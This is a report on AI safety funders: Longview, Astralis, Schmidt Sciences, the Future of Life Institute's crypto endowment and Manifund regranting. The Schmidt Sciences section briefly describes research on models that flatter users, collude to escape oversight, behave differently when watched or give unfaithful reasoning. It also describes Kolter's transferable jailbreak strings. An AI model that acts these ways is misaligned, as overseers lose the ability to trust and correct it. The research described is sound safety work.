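Astralis has a British and a Swedish branch. The groups it supports include the Singapore AI Safety Hub, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and the EU team of the Institute for Law & AI. Its donors come from several countries, and none of them dominates. It refuses money from the major AI companies. The case for this approach is that American funders may know too little about Asia and Europe to find the right people there, and that governments in those regions may listen more readily to groups without American backing.

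In its first 18 months, Astralis raised more than $30 million and spent it on at least 15 grantees. By August 2026 it had "mobilized" over $60 million for the year and planned to reach about $100 million. Manifund lists the $100 million as expected giving, but Astralis separately set a goal of $100 million in grants for 2027. This suggests that some of the money mobilized in 2026 will not reach grantees until later.

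Macroscopic started in 2019. One of its interests is how advanced AI systems will interact with each other. If companies and governments let such systems negotiate for them, two systems that both rely on threats could cause damage that neither owner wanted. A laboratory that tests one model at a time might miss this problem. Macroscopic also supports work on AI welfare, the study of whether AI systems could have interests of their own and how people should treat them if they do. It may advise people who want to give more than $1 million to these subjects, but it is not looking for donations.

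JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, started the Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023. By its own count, the fund has made more than 150 grants since September 2023, almost one a week, with the equivalent of about one full-time employee. A single decision-maker can act before a conference takes place or a researcher accepts another job. Coefficient Giving has praised the fund's technical safety grants, which is good evidence that at least some of its quick decisions were sound.

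### How much of the money is new

An adviser that moves $60 million has not necessarily added $60 million to the field. Some donors would have supported AI safety anyway, perhaps through Coefficient Giving or the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Suppose that an adviser costs $5 million a year. It has covered its costs if a small part of the money is new:

$5 million ÷ $60 million ≈ 8%

Advice can also justify its cost without attracting new money. If it makes the $60 million do 10% more good, the gain is worth $6 million. Longview is therefore quite plausibly worth what it costs, even on pessimistic assumptions about its donors.

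An adviser has the strongest claim to bringing in new money when a donor knows little about AI at their first meeting. Longview teaches such donors about the risks and introduces them to other philanthropists. It says it connected three donors with the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth, and that all three later signed. They might have signed without Longview, and the pledge does not commit them to AI safety, but such decisions can involve a great deal of money. Founders Pledge has an even stronger claim to bringing in new donors, because its members make their promise as entrepreneurs, often before they have any interest in AI, but only a small part of their money has reached AI safety so far.

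Longview's recent growth seems to depend partly on a different group. Its $100,000 service is only for donors who already understand the case for AI safety, and in 2025 its staff worked extensively with people they could help to give "better, faster, or more". Helping people give better or faster is useful, but it doesn't increase the amount they give.

Longview argues that even committed donors can do more good by supporting what the largest funders cannot. It looks for projects that these funders are unlikely to pay for in full, that need donors from a particular country or industry, or that would be safer with more than one source of income. It thinks this can make a donation several times as valuable as another dollar from existing funders, though it offers no calculation. In 2025 it named US policy advocacy as one of the neglected areas it had supported.

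Coefficient Giving now competes for the same donors. According to one of its job advertisements, it directed more than $250 million across all causes in 2025 from donors other than Moskovitz and Tuna, and it eventually wants to direct over $1 billion a year from such donors. If Longview disappeared, some of its clients would probably move to Coefficient Giving. They would still give, but the field would lose a second opinion on where their money should go.

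### Private reports, small teams and no open applications

Longview has a private fund for digital sentience, the possibility that AI systems have experiences that matter morally. Because the fund is private, critics have to guess what it will do rather than judge it by its grants. In a discussion of Longview's plans, one commenter endorsed the Frontier AI Fund but was doubtful about the digital sentience fund, expecting it to draw people into questions such as whether today's models are conscious and to neglect the treatment of digital minds in the distant future.

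The fund's manager replied that the long-term future was his main goal too, but that broad research and training were among the best ways to influence it. The commenter conceded that they did not know of any great grants he was missing. The two could argue only about his intentions and likely choices because there was no public list of grants.

Longview says that reporting privately allows it to support confidential projects and ambitious ones that will often fail. This is convincing for some grants, because a group that advises officials may lose access if its donors describe the work in public, and a researcher may not want a failed idea discussed online. But this reasoning does not explain why totals should be secret. Longview has since removed the amounts raised and paid out from the Frontier AI Fund's page, though neither amount identified a grantee.

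The Tactical Opportunities Fund publishes even less. Manifund estimates in its database that the fund has given $47 million since it started, but can itemise only 9% of that. In its own description, the fund says only that it has raised more than $30 million, and its website is still a placeholder.

Small teams are a related problem. At the start of 2025 Longview had two AI grantmakers, so its rule that two people must find a grant exceptional added little independent checking. The AI programme now has ten staff, and outside experts also comment on grants. But if the programme moves even $150 million to AI safety in 2026, each staff member will be responsible for $15 million on average.

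Small teams can change quickly. Christian Ruhl, who co-led the catastrophic risks fund at Founders Pledge in 2025 and developed much of the organisation's nuclear research, stepped down as co-lead during 2026. The programme's page now lists three people. Zhang's departure could end the Tactical Opportunities Fund. Its donors accept that risk in return for speed, but the risk also affects grantees who depend on the fund.

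None of these advisers and funds has a general application form for AI safety. Longview and Astralis look for projects themselves, and Macroscopic accepts emails but does not answer most proposals. An open form would bring in more applications than a small team could read properly. When Longview, Founders Pledge and two other funders held an open call on nuclear risks, almost 500 people and organisations applied and 12 received money, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York.

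Longview sometimes issues funding calls on narrower subjects, such as controls built into AI chips. It also expects its staff to look beyond existing projects. Longview Philanthropy's *US AI Policy Grantmaker* (2026) asks them to find founders for new organisations and build relationships across the political spectrum.

This can find people who would never have applied, but it favours those the grantmakers are likely to meet. A newcomer in a city without an AI safety community has a better chance with BlueDot, which takes applications from strangers and offers to introduce recipients of its seed grants to Longview.

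## Schmidt Sciences and funding safety as academic science

Schmidt Sciences, a research foundation, publishes lists of scientific questions and invites researchers anywhere in the world to propose ways of answering them, whereas Longview and Astralis choose whom to approach. Computer scientists can apply to Schmidt Sciences for several million dollars without having met anyone in the AI safety community.

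Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011, founded Schmidt Sciences with his wife, Wendy, in 2024. The foundation also supports astrophysics, biology, climate science and space research.

### Why safety needs universities

The companies that build the largest AI models also do most of the safety research on them. But according to Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, they have more reason to pay for better products than for basic research whose benefits are years away or go to everyone. University researchers could do this work, but they often lack the computing power and model access they need, so the foundation wants philanthropists to support them.

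Schmidt Sciences also thinks the field's methods are immature. Developers can easily train a model to pass many safety tests, and a model that behaves well in a short test may behave differently during a long task or when it can use tools. The foundation's research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, compares AI development to alchemy because developers add data and computing power, train for longer and hope that good properties emerge. Engineers can calculate how much weight a bridge will bear before anyone drives across it, but nobody can yet make a comparable prediction about an AI model in a situation its developers never tested.

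### From AI2050 to a safety programme

The Schmidts' older AI programme, AI2050, asks researchers to imagine that AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial by 2050 and to work on the problems people must have solved to get there. The couple has committed $125 million to it over five years, according to Wikipedia's *Schmidt Sciences*. The third group, of 25 fellows, was to receive up to $12 million over two years, and the fourth, in November 2025, had 28 fellows and $18 million. The 2026 group also has 28 members. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, counts 22 of them as early in their careers.

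Only some of this is safety work. The 2025 fellows' projects included work on trustworthy models, but also medical research and AI systems that do science.

The foundation started a separate programme, AI Safety Science, in February 2025 with $10 million for 27 projects, an average of about $370,000 each. The first grants funded research into better ways to test large language models, according to Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). The Center for AI Safety offered computing power, and OpenAI gave the researchers access to its models.

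The grantees included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, who is best known for criticising exaggerated claims about AI. Bengio was already a leading voice on AI risk, so Narayanan is better evidence that the programme can reach people outside the AI safety community.

Schmidt Sciences later renamed the programme Science of Trustworthy AI. In early 2026 it added a second group of projects on inference-time compute, the extra computation a model does while working on an answer. Manifund counts 21 of these projects, while Schmidt Sciences lists 20 and has not published their total cost.

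### The questions and the judges

One of the agenda's three aims is to explain why models that do well in training still go wrong. For example, a developer who rewards a model when users approve of its answers may get a model that flatters people instead of helping them. The agenda includes research on finding warning signs of such failures before a model is released.

Another aim is to improve tests and remedies. A test has construct validity if it measures the property its designers care about, and predictive validity if its results predict how a model will behave in real use. A written ethics exam could easily lack both, since a model may know the right answers and still act differently.

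The third aim is to oversee AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In one proposed method, two models argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, in the hope that recognising an error once it is pointed out is easier than finding it. The agenda also covers groups of AI systems, which might collude to escape oversight even if each seems harmless alone.

The programme's scope excludes policy and governance, filters that block harmful requests, and attempts to trick models in ways that don't contribute to a broader understanding of robustness.

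Schmidt Sciences staff and outside experts judge proposals on their fit with the agenda, scientific quality, possible impact, feasibility, team and cost. The foundation warns applicants against vague plans that begin "we will explore", and against new benchmarks without a good argument that they measure what matters. It also asks them to explain what people would learn if the project failed. For the largest grants, it prioritizes projects that are a main focus of the lead researcher's work, which should discourage professors from just lending their names.

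Schmidt Sciences allows no more than 10% of a grant to go to overhead, such as buildings and administration. American research universities often add 50% or more to a project's direct costs for overhead. At 50%, a $1 million grant would pay for about $667,000 of research, but under the foundation's cap it pays for at least $900,000. The university has to make up the difference from other sources or accept less money for overhead.

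The foundation funds long projects through one-year gifts and bases each renewal partly on progress so far, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. This makes it easier to stop a disappointing project, but harder for a university to promise a young researcher a three-year job. If a university needs the full salary in advance, the foundation may pay for several years at once. Checking whether a foreign institution qualifies for charitable money can take another 90 days.

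### Four projects

Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon is studying why an attack developed for one AI model often works on others. In 2023, he and his colleagues used openly available models to search automatically for strings of text that would override the models' safety training. Many of the strings also worked on commercial systems whose inner workings the researchers could not see, including ChatGPT, Claude and Google Bard. If the attacks transfer because all these models learn something in common from similar data, a company cannot protect its model just by keeping it secret. This result came before the Schmidt Sciences grant, so it is a good reason to fund Kolter but does not show what the grant achieved.

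Bengio has proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals of its own. One of the first 27 projects uses a language model to build a guardrail as a step towards it. In Bengio's scheme, the guardrail estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocks it if the risk is too high. But the guardrail itself has to be reliable in unfamiliar situations, where current models are weakest.

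Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, but the text does not always reflect how they reached the answer. Vasilis Syrgkanis of Stanford University and Andrew Ilyas of Carnegie Mellon want to make these explanations more accurate. One simple check is to add a hint to a question. If the hint changes the model's answer but does not appear in its explanation, the explanation has left out a real cause. Accuracy matters for safety because some developers plan to catch dangerous behaviour by reading a model's reasoning.

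A model trained not to reveal private or dangerous information in its answers may still reveal it in its written reasoning. Atlas Wang's team at UT Austin is developing methods to remove such information from both. Information that no longer appears in the text may still be stored in the model, so a convincing test would have to try to recover it in other ways.

Other projects study whether models behave differently when they detect that someone is watching, or how to tell whether a model was trained on a test's questions. The foundation's public list includes the projects' titles but not their findings, so outsiders cannot easily judge what the first $10 million has produced.

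### The three calls of 2026

The foundation invited much larger proposals in 2026:

| Call | Deadline | Size of each award | Length | Decisions due |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI | 17 May | Up to $1M, or $1M–$5M and possibly more | 1–3 years | Summer 2026 |
| Interpretability | 26 May | $300,000–$1M | 1–3 years | Summer 2026 |
| Multi-agent safety | 8 August | Up to $300,000, or $300,000–$1M | 1–2 years | Autumn 2026 |

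By 1 November, the foundation had not announced recipients for any of the three calls, although it had set a summer date for two of them. It has not published budgets for the first two calls. Manifund estimates the foundation's AI safety giving in 2026 at $20 million.

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. For this call, Schmidt Sciences wanted methods that detect when a model's output contradicts what it internally represents as true, and that can then steer the model towards honesty. The methods have to beat simpler ones that use only the model's outputs, to show that looking inside the model adds something. The foundation even welcomed evidence that ordinary training works better than interpretability. It calls the programme a pilot and says good results may lead to a much larger investment.

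It is also organising a competition on the same problem with David Bau of Northeastern University. Teams of investigators will have to find deceptive behaviour in models without knowing in advance what to look for, which is closer to what a company faces when it checks a new model.

The multi-agent call covers risks that arise when AI systems belonging to different people interact. For example, shopping agents could together cause wild price swings even if each followed its owner's instructions. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) asks for simulated marketplaces to study such effects, and for ways to monitor large groups of agents and verify their identities. The call offers up to $10 million in total, enough for ten of the largest awards. Its funders also include the Cooperative AI Foundation, Google's charitable arm and ARIA, a British government research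 agency. They have not said how much each will contribute.

### Money from AI companies and the British government

University researchers can also get money from the AI industry. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded, started an AI Safety Fund in October 2023 with just over $10 million from the companies and from philanthropists including Eric Schmidt and Jaan Tallinn. The fund distributed most of this money in 2024 and 2025 and announced its latest grants in December 2025. It now plans to spend the rest on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks.

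The fund was small for companies of that size, and they have not announced more money for it. This supports the Schmidts' argument that industry will not reliably pay for basic safety research. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft also support the Alignment Project, a pool of more than £27 million that the UK government's AI Security Institute runs to fund alignment research. OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it was giving $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), roughly a fifth of the pool. Schmidt Sciences and the Tactical Opportunities Fund are among the project's philanthropic backers, but Manifund does not list how much either gave, so their share is unclear.

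A government institute can give researchers more than money, because its own staff test advanced models. But a pool with many backers is less independent of each of them. Kolter, for example, sits on the Alignment Project's advisory board and on the board of OpenAI, which helps fund the project.

These funders also support some groups that other safety funders already know well. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Fund as major supporters of FAR AI, alongside Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open calls can bring in newcomers, but established safety laboratories with experienced staff will often write better proposals.

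### Slow grants, useful products and an investor's money

Academic research may be too slow to keep up with AI. Applicants to the trustworthy AI call had waited five and a half months by 1 November, while BlueDot decides on its small grants in about five days. A three-year project that starts in 2027 will finish in 2030, when the models it was designed to study will probably be obsolete.

The foundation responds by looking for findings that outlast particular models. This is convincing for a project like Kolter's, since an explanation of why attacks on one model also work on others could help protect future models. It is less convincing for the many projects that build tests and benchmarks, which can become useless within a year or two. BlueDot's speed is also a poor standard for a $5 million project, where a bad choice would be far worse than a few weeks of delay. Still, the foundation should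 at least meet its own deadlines if it wants academics to work on urgent problems.

Some of the research may also make AI more powerful or easier to sell. Manifund says the foundation's wider AI portfolio leans towards beneficial uses and faster progress. Even within the safety programme, one project aims for AI agents with "five nines" of reliability, meaning they succeed 99.999% of the time. More reliable agents cause fewer accidents, but customers will also trust them with more, and companies already have strong reasons to build them. The multi-agent call addresses this by asking applicants why commercial interests are unlikely to solve their research problem without philanthropy. The other two calls do not list this criterion, although it would be sensible for them too.

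Eric Schmidt's investments create a different conflict. He invested in the 2021 Anthropic funding round that Tallinn led, and he ran Google for years, whose AI laboratory is a partner in the multi-agent call. A critic could point out that the safety agenda leaves out policy, including research on rules that might cost AI investors money. Tallinn does fund work on such rules.

There are good replies to this criticism. A programme for technical science would probably exclude policy whoever paid for it, and other funders support policy work. The foundation usually gives its money as gifts and does not claim ownership of the results, so a professor can publish findings that embarrass an AI company. Choosing a critic like Narayanan also counts in its favour. But independent grantees cannot fully correct for a biased choice of questions. The foundation could make its choices easier to trust by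 publishing how it handles its founders' investments.

The loss of staff is a more immediate problem. Michael Belinsky, who led the safety programme and directed Schmidt Sciences' AI institute, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026. Applicants to two of the calls were still waiting for decisions. Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor by November, and Manifund estimates that it has the equivalent of only two people working on AI safety.

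Outside reviewers can judge proposals without a permanent director, and the programme has an advisory board that includes JueYan Zhang of the Tactical Opportunities Fund. The foundation is also recruiting scientists and up to three resident fellows for 2027, whose possible subjects include trustworthy AI. But none of these people can promise that the programme will continue. Researchers funded one year at a time need someone at the foundation who knows their work and will argue for renewing their funding.

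## Vitalik Buterin's 2021 gift and the Future of Life Institute

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) does not have to ask outside donors to renew its funding each year. In May 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave it tokens worth about $666 million at market prices. FLI's total revenue in 2020 was $482,479.

### Half the supply of a joke currency

Shiba Inu is a memecoin, a cryptocurrency that starts as an internet joke and has no business behind it. Its anonymous developers launched it in 2020 and sent half of the tokens to Buterin's public wallet. He had not asked for them, but anyone can send tokens to an Ethereum address without permission. The developers gained publicity, and buyers could assume that a famous programmer would probably leave his half alone.

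A boom in memecoins then made Buterin's tokens worth billions of dollars on paper. In May 2021 he gave away a large part of them and destroyed most of the rest by sending them to an address nobody can use. He said he did not want to hold that kind of power.

The other main recipient was a Covid relief fund in India. McGregor, Lau and Mukherji (2021) reported in *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India’s COVID-19 crisis?* that Buterin sent the fund more than 50 trillion Shiba Inu coins and some other memecoins, worth an estimated $1.2 billion.

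### Paper value and cash

People usually value a holding of tokens by multiplying the number of tokens by the latest price. But that price may come from small trades, and a large sale pushes it down.

Memecoins often trade through automated pools. A simple pool holds tokens and dollars, and adjusts its price so that the number of tokens multiplied by the number of dollars stays the same. Suppose that a pool holds 1 million tokens and $1 million, so a token costs $1. A charity owns another 1 million tokens, worth $1 million on paper. If it sells them all at once, the pool will hold 2 million tokens, and its dollars will fall to:

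(1 million × $1 million) ÷ 2 million = $500,000

The charity gets the other $500,000, which is half the paper value of its tokens, and the price drops to 25 cents. A charity selling 9 million tokens, worth $9 million on paper, would get $900,000.

Selling slowly can raise more. If the charity sells 100,000 tokens at a time, and new buyers bring the price back to $1 after each sale, ten sales will raise about $909,000. But new buyers may not come, and a memecoin's price can collapse before the charity finishes selling.

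FLI did well by this standard. InfluenceWatch's *Future of Life Institute (FLI)* puts the gift at $665.8 million, which fits the $670.5 million in total contributions on FLI's 2021 tax return. FLI also reported a loss of $123.6 million on asset sales that year, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, a collection of its returns. If the whole loss came from the tokens, FLI received:

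$665.8 million − $123.6 million = $542.2 million

That is 81% of the recorded value. The totals on the return do not show who bought the tokens or how long the sales took. FLI had almost finished selling by the end of 2022, when it held $28,400 in digital assets.

*Vitalik Buterin Distances Himself From Future of Life Institute* (2026), an article on the website of the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC, reports that FLI and the Indian fund converted nearly $500 million. If that is a combined total, it is too low, because FLI's tax return implies that FLI alone raised more.

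### Where the money went

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) had net assets of $537.1 million at the end of 2021 and $11.6 million a year later. In 2022 it made $372.7 million in grants and lost $150.8 million on investments, in a bad year for both shares and cryptocurrency, according to its *2023 financial statement*.

About half of the grant money went to two new organisations linked to FLI. The *Future of Life Institute* profile on Kindora, a website that helps charities find funders, lists $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation and $25 million for the Future of Life Foundation. Kindora dates both grants to 2025, but the Lightcone Foundation's tax return shows that its money arrived in 2022. The recipients of most of the remaining $185 million are harder to identify. The other grants on Kindora's list would account for less than a fifth of it, even if they all dated from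 2022.

In 2022 the Lightcone Foundation had no employees, and its four directors all sat on FLI's board, according to Siviq, a database of tax returns. They were Max Tegmark, his wife Meia Chita-Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn and Anthony Aguirre, who is FLI's executive director. The foundation kept most of its money in publicly traded securities. It also put $10 million in a donor-advised fund, an account from which it can recommend grants later. The foundation has no connection with Lightcone Commons, Habryka's funding platform.

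FLI now gets nearly all its money from this foundation. The Future of Life Institute's *Financial Statements* for 2025 record $45.2 million from the Lightcone Foundation, while all other donors together gave less than $37,000. FLI's spending has grown quickly since 2024:

| Year | Grants | Other spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Not given | Not given | $16.1M |
| 2022 | $372.7M | $6.3M | $379.0M |
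| 2023 | $9.2M | $7.1M | $16.3M |
| 2024 | $7.3M | $10.1M | $17.4M |
| 2025 | $26.7M | $19.5M | $46.2M |

The grant figures for 2023 and 2024 come from the Future of Life Institute's *2024 FLI Audited Financials*. A figure of $7.08 million for 2025, covering eight grants, is about a quarter of the audited total. FLI's accounts do not list the recipients, so it is unclear where the other $19.6 million went.

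FLI calls part of Buterin's gift an endowment, but it may not last long at this rate of spending. Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation* lists the foundation's assets at $174.4 million, apparently for the end of 2024. Without investment gains, that would cover less than four years of payments at the 2025 level. Other related organisations may hold more reserves.

### Fellowships, research calls and a news site

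FLI used some of the money to train researchers. In 2022 it chose eight doctoral students and one postdoctoral researcher as its first Vitalik Buterin Fellows in AI Existential Safety, and promised them tuition, a stipend and a research budget. It has since reportedly paused the doctoral programme.

FLI also invites proposals on particular subjects. One call paid for research on the humanitarian effects of nuclear war, including fires, smoke and food shortages. Another offered $15,000 each for designs of global institutions to govern AI. In a more recent call, FLI seeks ways to stop AI from concentrating power in a few hands, a concern it shares with the Survival and Flourishing Fund's Freedom Track. Through its Digital Media Accelerator, FLI supports people who make online content about the risks of AI.

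FLI chooses other grantees directly. Its *2022 Annual Report* (2023) lists $1 million for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, $450,000 for a programme at Berkeley that trains AI policy researchers, and $170,000 for a group that advises screenwriters on subjects such as nuclear weapons. Kindora's list includes $1.5 million for the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI and $365,000 for work with Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI.

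Some of the largest grants are only loosely connected to AI safety. FLI and the Lightcone Foundation have together given about $16.3 million to the Improve the News Foundation, which Tegmark founded to help readers compare how different outlets cover the same story. That is more than twice what FLI awarded in the whole 2015 research programme that Musk's gift made possible. FLI also gave $1.1 million to Wise Ancestors, which preserves genetic samples of endangered species. Aguirre was on its board by 2025.

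A board that funds its own members' projects needs to show that it compared them with outside proposals. The published lists give each grant's purpose but don't include any alternatives the board considered. A defender could argue that societies need reliable news to make sensible decisions about AI, and that FLI's mission covers more than AI.

### The case for an endowed campaigner

FLI believes that how people develop and use powerful technology will affect the future of life more than anything else. It wants governments to set the rules for that technology, and describes its policy staff as a bridge between technical experts and the public institutions with the authority to act. Its public campaigns are meant to make government action politically possible.

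A law can bind all companies at once, including those that might otherwise ignore a safety technique that slows them down or refuse to pause while their rivals continue. Campaigners can also get results within months, while a new research field may take years to produce anything a developer can use.

The EU's AI Act is FLI's most detailed example of its influence on policy. In August 2021 FLI sent the European Commission recommendations on general-purpose AI, systems such as GPT-3 that people can use for many tasks. The Slovenian government, which then chaired negotiations between EU member states, proposed leaving such systems out of the law. FLI kept lobbying, and in May 2022 the French government, which had taken over the chair, proposed requirements for developers of these systems. The European Parliament's version of June 2023 also covered them. FLI claims an "instrumental role" in their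 inclusion.

The sequence of events fits FLI's account, and FLI was working on the subject before most politicians had heard of it. But other organisations also lobbied for these rules, and the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 made it much harder to leave such systems out. FLI probably helped to keep the issue under discussion in 2021 and 2022, when a small number of well-informed advocates could have more influence.

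FLI's public appeals have been less successful. Its open letter of March 2023 attracted a great deal of attention, but the leading laboratories did not pause. FLI can reply that one letter was always unlikely to stop an industry, and that public concern has to grow before politicians will risk opposing large companies.

Buterin's gift makes this strategy easier to sustain. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) did very little fundraising in 2022 and received almost no donations, yet it could keep its staff in Brussels and Washington. FLI states on its *Finances* page that it takes no money from governments, large technology companies or any company trying to build artificial general intelligence, including Anthropic and Musk's SpaceXAI. A group that needed their money might hesitate before asking for laws they oppose. In its *2023 Annual Report* (2025), FLI also calls work on extreme risks badly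 under-resourced and sees a great opportunity to make more grants.

### A board that needs nobody's permission

FLI's board can continue with a strategy that most donors would no longer support because, unlike an organisation that raises money every year, FLI does not have to persuade donors that its last year went well. The same few people have also overseen the foundation that funds FLI, so that foundation provides little independent control.

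FLI replies that its five directors check whether its policy positions fit the mission, and that a conflict-of-interest policy applies to all of them. Independent accountants audit its books every year. Buterin, by far its largest donor, has no formal or informal role in its decisions.

These are reasonable protections against a donor who wants to buy influence or an employee who misuses money, but they do less to correct a board that is honestly mistaken. Auditors check whether FLI recorded a grant properly, not whether a different grant would have done more good. Public criticism provides some pressure, and FLI has shown that it can change its mind. In 2022 it withdrew a grant offer, which Tegmark addressed in a public statement.

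Tallinn's position is also awkward because he is one of FLI's five directors and an early investor in Anthropic, whose money FLI refuses. FLI discloses that he has donated to it and applies the same rules to him as to the other directors. A stronger policy would keep him out of decisions that directly affect Anthropic.

A second objection is that FLI has moved from research to campaigning. In 2015 it was best known for paying computer scientists to study AI safety. Its annual spending on media and outreach grew from about $660,000 in 2022 to $5.8 million in 2025.

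Grants still made up 58% of FLI's spending in 2025, and FLI says it bases its policy positions on the latest science. But its grants fund advocacy as well as research. Kindora lists a $2.47 million grant for several projects, including Encode, which campaigns for AI laws, Tarbell, which supports journalism about AI, and university research on nuclear war. Working out how much still goes to research would require a full list of the 2025 grants.

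The shift may still be right. Technical AI safety had very few funders in 2015 and has many more now, including Schmidt Sciences and Coefficient Giving. Fewer donors can or will pay for a public campaign against the plans of the largest AI companies. The value of FLI's choice therefore depends mostly on whether its campaigns lead to good laws, and much less on whether research is valuable in general.

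### Buterin's later views

Buterin publicly distanced himself from FLI in March 2026 because of its turn towards policy advocacy. He warned that aggressive campaigns on AI policy could cause a backlash, according to MEXC. He would rather support technology that makes society more resilient, including better cybersecurity and early pandemic detection.

This follows from Buterin's argument, which he has made since 2023 under the name "d/acc", for speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. Secure software makes a hospital safer whichever company builds the most capable AI, and the hospital can adopt it without waiting for governments to agree on a treaty. Defensive tools also don't give anyone new authority over everyone else, which matters to Buterin, who destroyed most of a fortune because he did not want the power that came with it.

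Defensive technology also has limits. Better pandemic detection would help against a terrorist who uses AI to design a virus, but much less against an AI system that is better at finding weaknesses than people are at fixing them. Buterin has accepted that stronger measures might become necessary. In a January 2025 essay, he discussed making AI developers or users liable for harm, and a way for governments to temporarily cut the world's available computing power in an emergency. Both he and FLI take the danger seriously and can imagine deliberately slowing AI down, so their dispute is partly about tactics.

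Buterin has also supported technical research more directly. MIRI reported receiving about $764,000 from him in its 2017 fundraiser, and he gave it ether worth about $4.4 million in May 2021, the same month as his gift to FLI. MIRI has since moved towards public advocacy as well, and now campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development.

Buterin cannot redirect the money he gave FLI, because the gift was unconditional.

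## Regranting, impact certificates and other ways to spread the decisions

Buterin has also proposed ways to fund good causes without leaving the decision to one board or foundation. One is to pay for work after it has succeeded, an idea that the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano also developed. Manifund started in 2023 to test this idea, according to its retrospective, *What happened to impact markets*. While the first projects were under way, Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of FTX's charitable fund, suggested that Manifund organise regranting, which gives individuals their own grant budgets, and introduced a donor. Regranting soon became a much larger part of Manifund's work.

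### The case for many deciders

Good projects often start among people who already know each other, and no grantmaker can know everyone. Evan Hubinger, the main regrantor behind the first grant to Timaeus, had mentored Timaeus co-founder Jesse Hoogland. Richardson (2025), in *What makes a good "regrant"?*, considers this the ideal case, because donors who trusted Hubinger could benefit from his private knowledge of Hoogland.

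Manifund also argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional's last $100,000. Someone who makes a few grants a year can pick the best ideas they come across, while a professional with a large budget has to fund many weaker ones too. Regrantors also keep their jobs in the field, which Oliver Habryka thinks matters a great deal. He told Chen that professional grantmakers suffer from not doing the work themselves.

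Committees tend to reject unusual ideas. Suppose that a good but odd proposal appeals to one expert in five. If five experts vote and three have to agree, it has about a 6% chance of approval. If each of them has a separate budget, the chance that at least one will fund it is:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

When each regrantor can fund projects alone, having more regrantors raises the chance that a proposal gets funded, even if it is harmful. This problem, known as the unilateralist's curse, makes regranting better suited to small experiments than to projects that could do serious damage.

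A single decision-maker is also fast. Manifund (2025) says money can reach a grantee's bank account less than a week after a regrantor recommends the grant. BlueDot's quick grants and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's speculation grants are similarly fast.

### How regranting works on Manifund

For 2025, Manifund gave budgets of at least $100,000 to people including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Joel Becker of METR. It looks for people who have spotted good projects early and can spend five or more hours a month on grants. It also wants them to represent a range of cities, subjects and employers, and mostly avoids people who already make grants elsewhere. One exception was Aidan O'Gara of Longview, which rarely considers grants under $200,000. With a Manifund budget, he could make small grants and support projects that Longview might not want to endorse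 publicly.

Anyone can post a proposal on the website, where regrantors and other donors can question the applicant and add money. Regrantors can also approach people who have not applied. They publish a reason for each grant, which may persuade others to contribute. Hoogland thinks the public support for Timaeus helped it win later grants, including $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

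Before paying a grant, Manifund checks that it is legitimate, legal and within Manifund's mission, but mostly leaves the regrantor to judge its quality. Donors who fund a regrantor's budget cannot veto individual grants. Manifund's *Legal notes*, a working document, says that staff need to record why each project counts as charitable and that grantees abroad must track their spending.

The programme has run every year since 2023:

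| Programme | People with budgets | Money |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 with up to about $400,000 each and 11 with about $50,000 each | $1.8M in budgets |
| 2024 | 6 | About $1.6M in budgets |
| 2025, running to mid-2026 | 13 | $2.0M in 146 grants |

By July 2026, regrantors had made 331 grants worth $5.1 million to 201 projects, according to Manifund's *Where regrantors give*. The table adds up to slightly more because its first two rows show budgets.

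A committee would probably have been reluctant to approve some of the 2025 grants. Gavin Leech gave $97,000 for a feature film about people gradually losing control to AI, and two regrantors together gave about $10,000 for a musical about AI safety. But five projects received 43% of the money. The largest sum, $365,000, went to Forethought, which studies how society could handle the arrival of superintelligent AI. Nanda had asked it to apply and gave $200,000 himself. Lightcone Infrastructure received $135,000. It was already well known, though two of its supporters said it had trouble raising money from the usual funders.

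### Early grants and poor fits

Timaeus is Manifund's best-known success, but larger funders have funded other projects after its regrantors did. In 2023 and 2024, Becker and Hubinger gave about $37,000 to ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on China and technology. Its two staff worked part-time on a budget of $35,000 a year, and the founder, Jordan Schneider, did paid consulting to support himself. Becker thought philanthropists were avoiding China because they lacked expertise and feared the politics. ChinaTalk now has five full-time staff and has received money from Macroscopic and Coefficient Giving. It was reporting on the Chinese AI company DeepSeek before most Western media noticed it.

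Neuronpedia received its first funding, $2,500, in July 2023. It started as a game and later became a set of free tools for studying the inside of AI models. Google DeepMind and Anthropic use these tools. The Long-Term Future Fund, the Tactical Opportunities Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund later supported Neuronpedia.

As with Timaeus, Manifund picked these cases with hindsight, partly from a ranking by the AI model Claude, so they do not show how often regrantors find good projects early.

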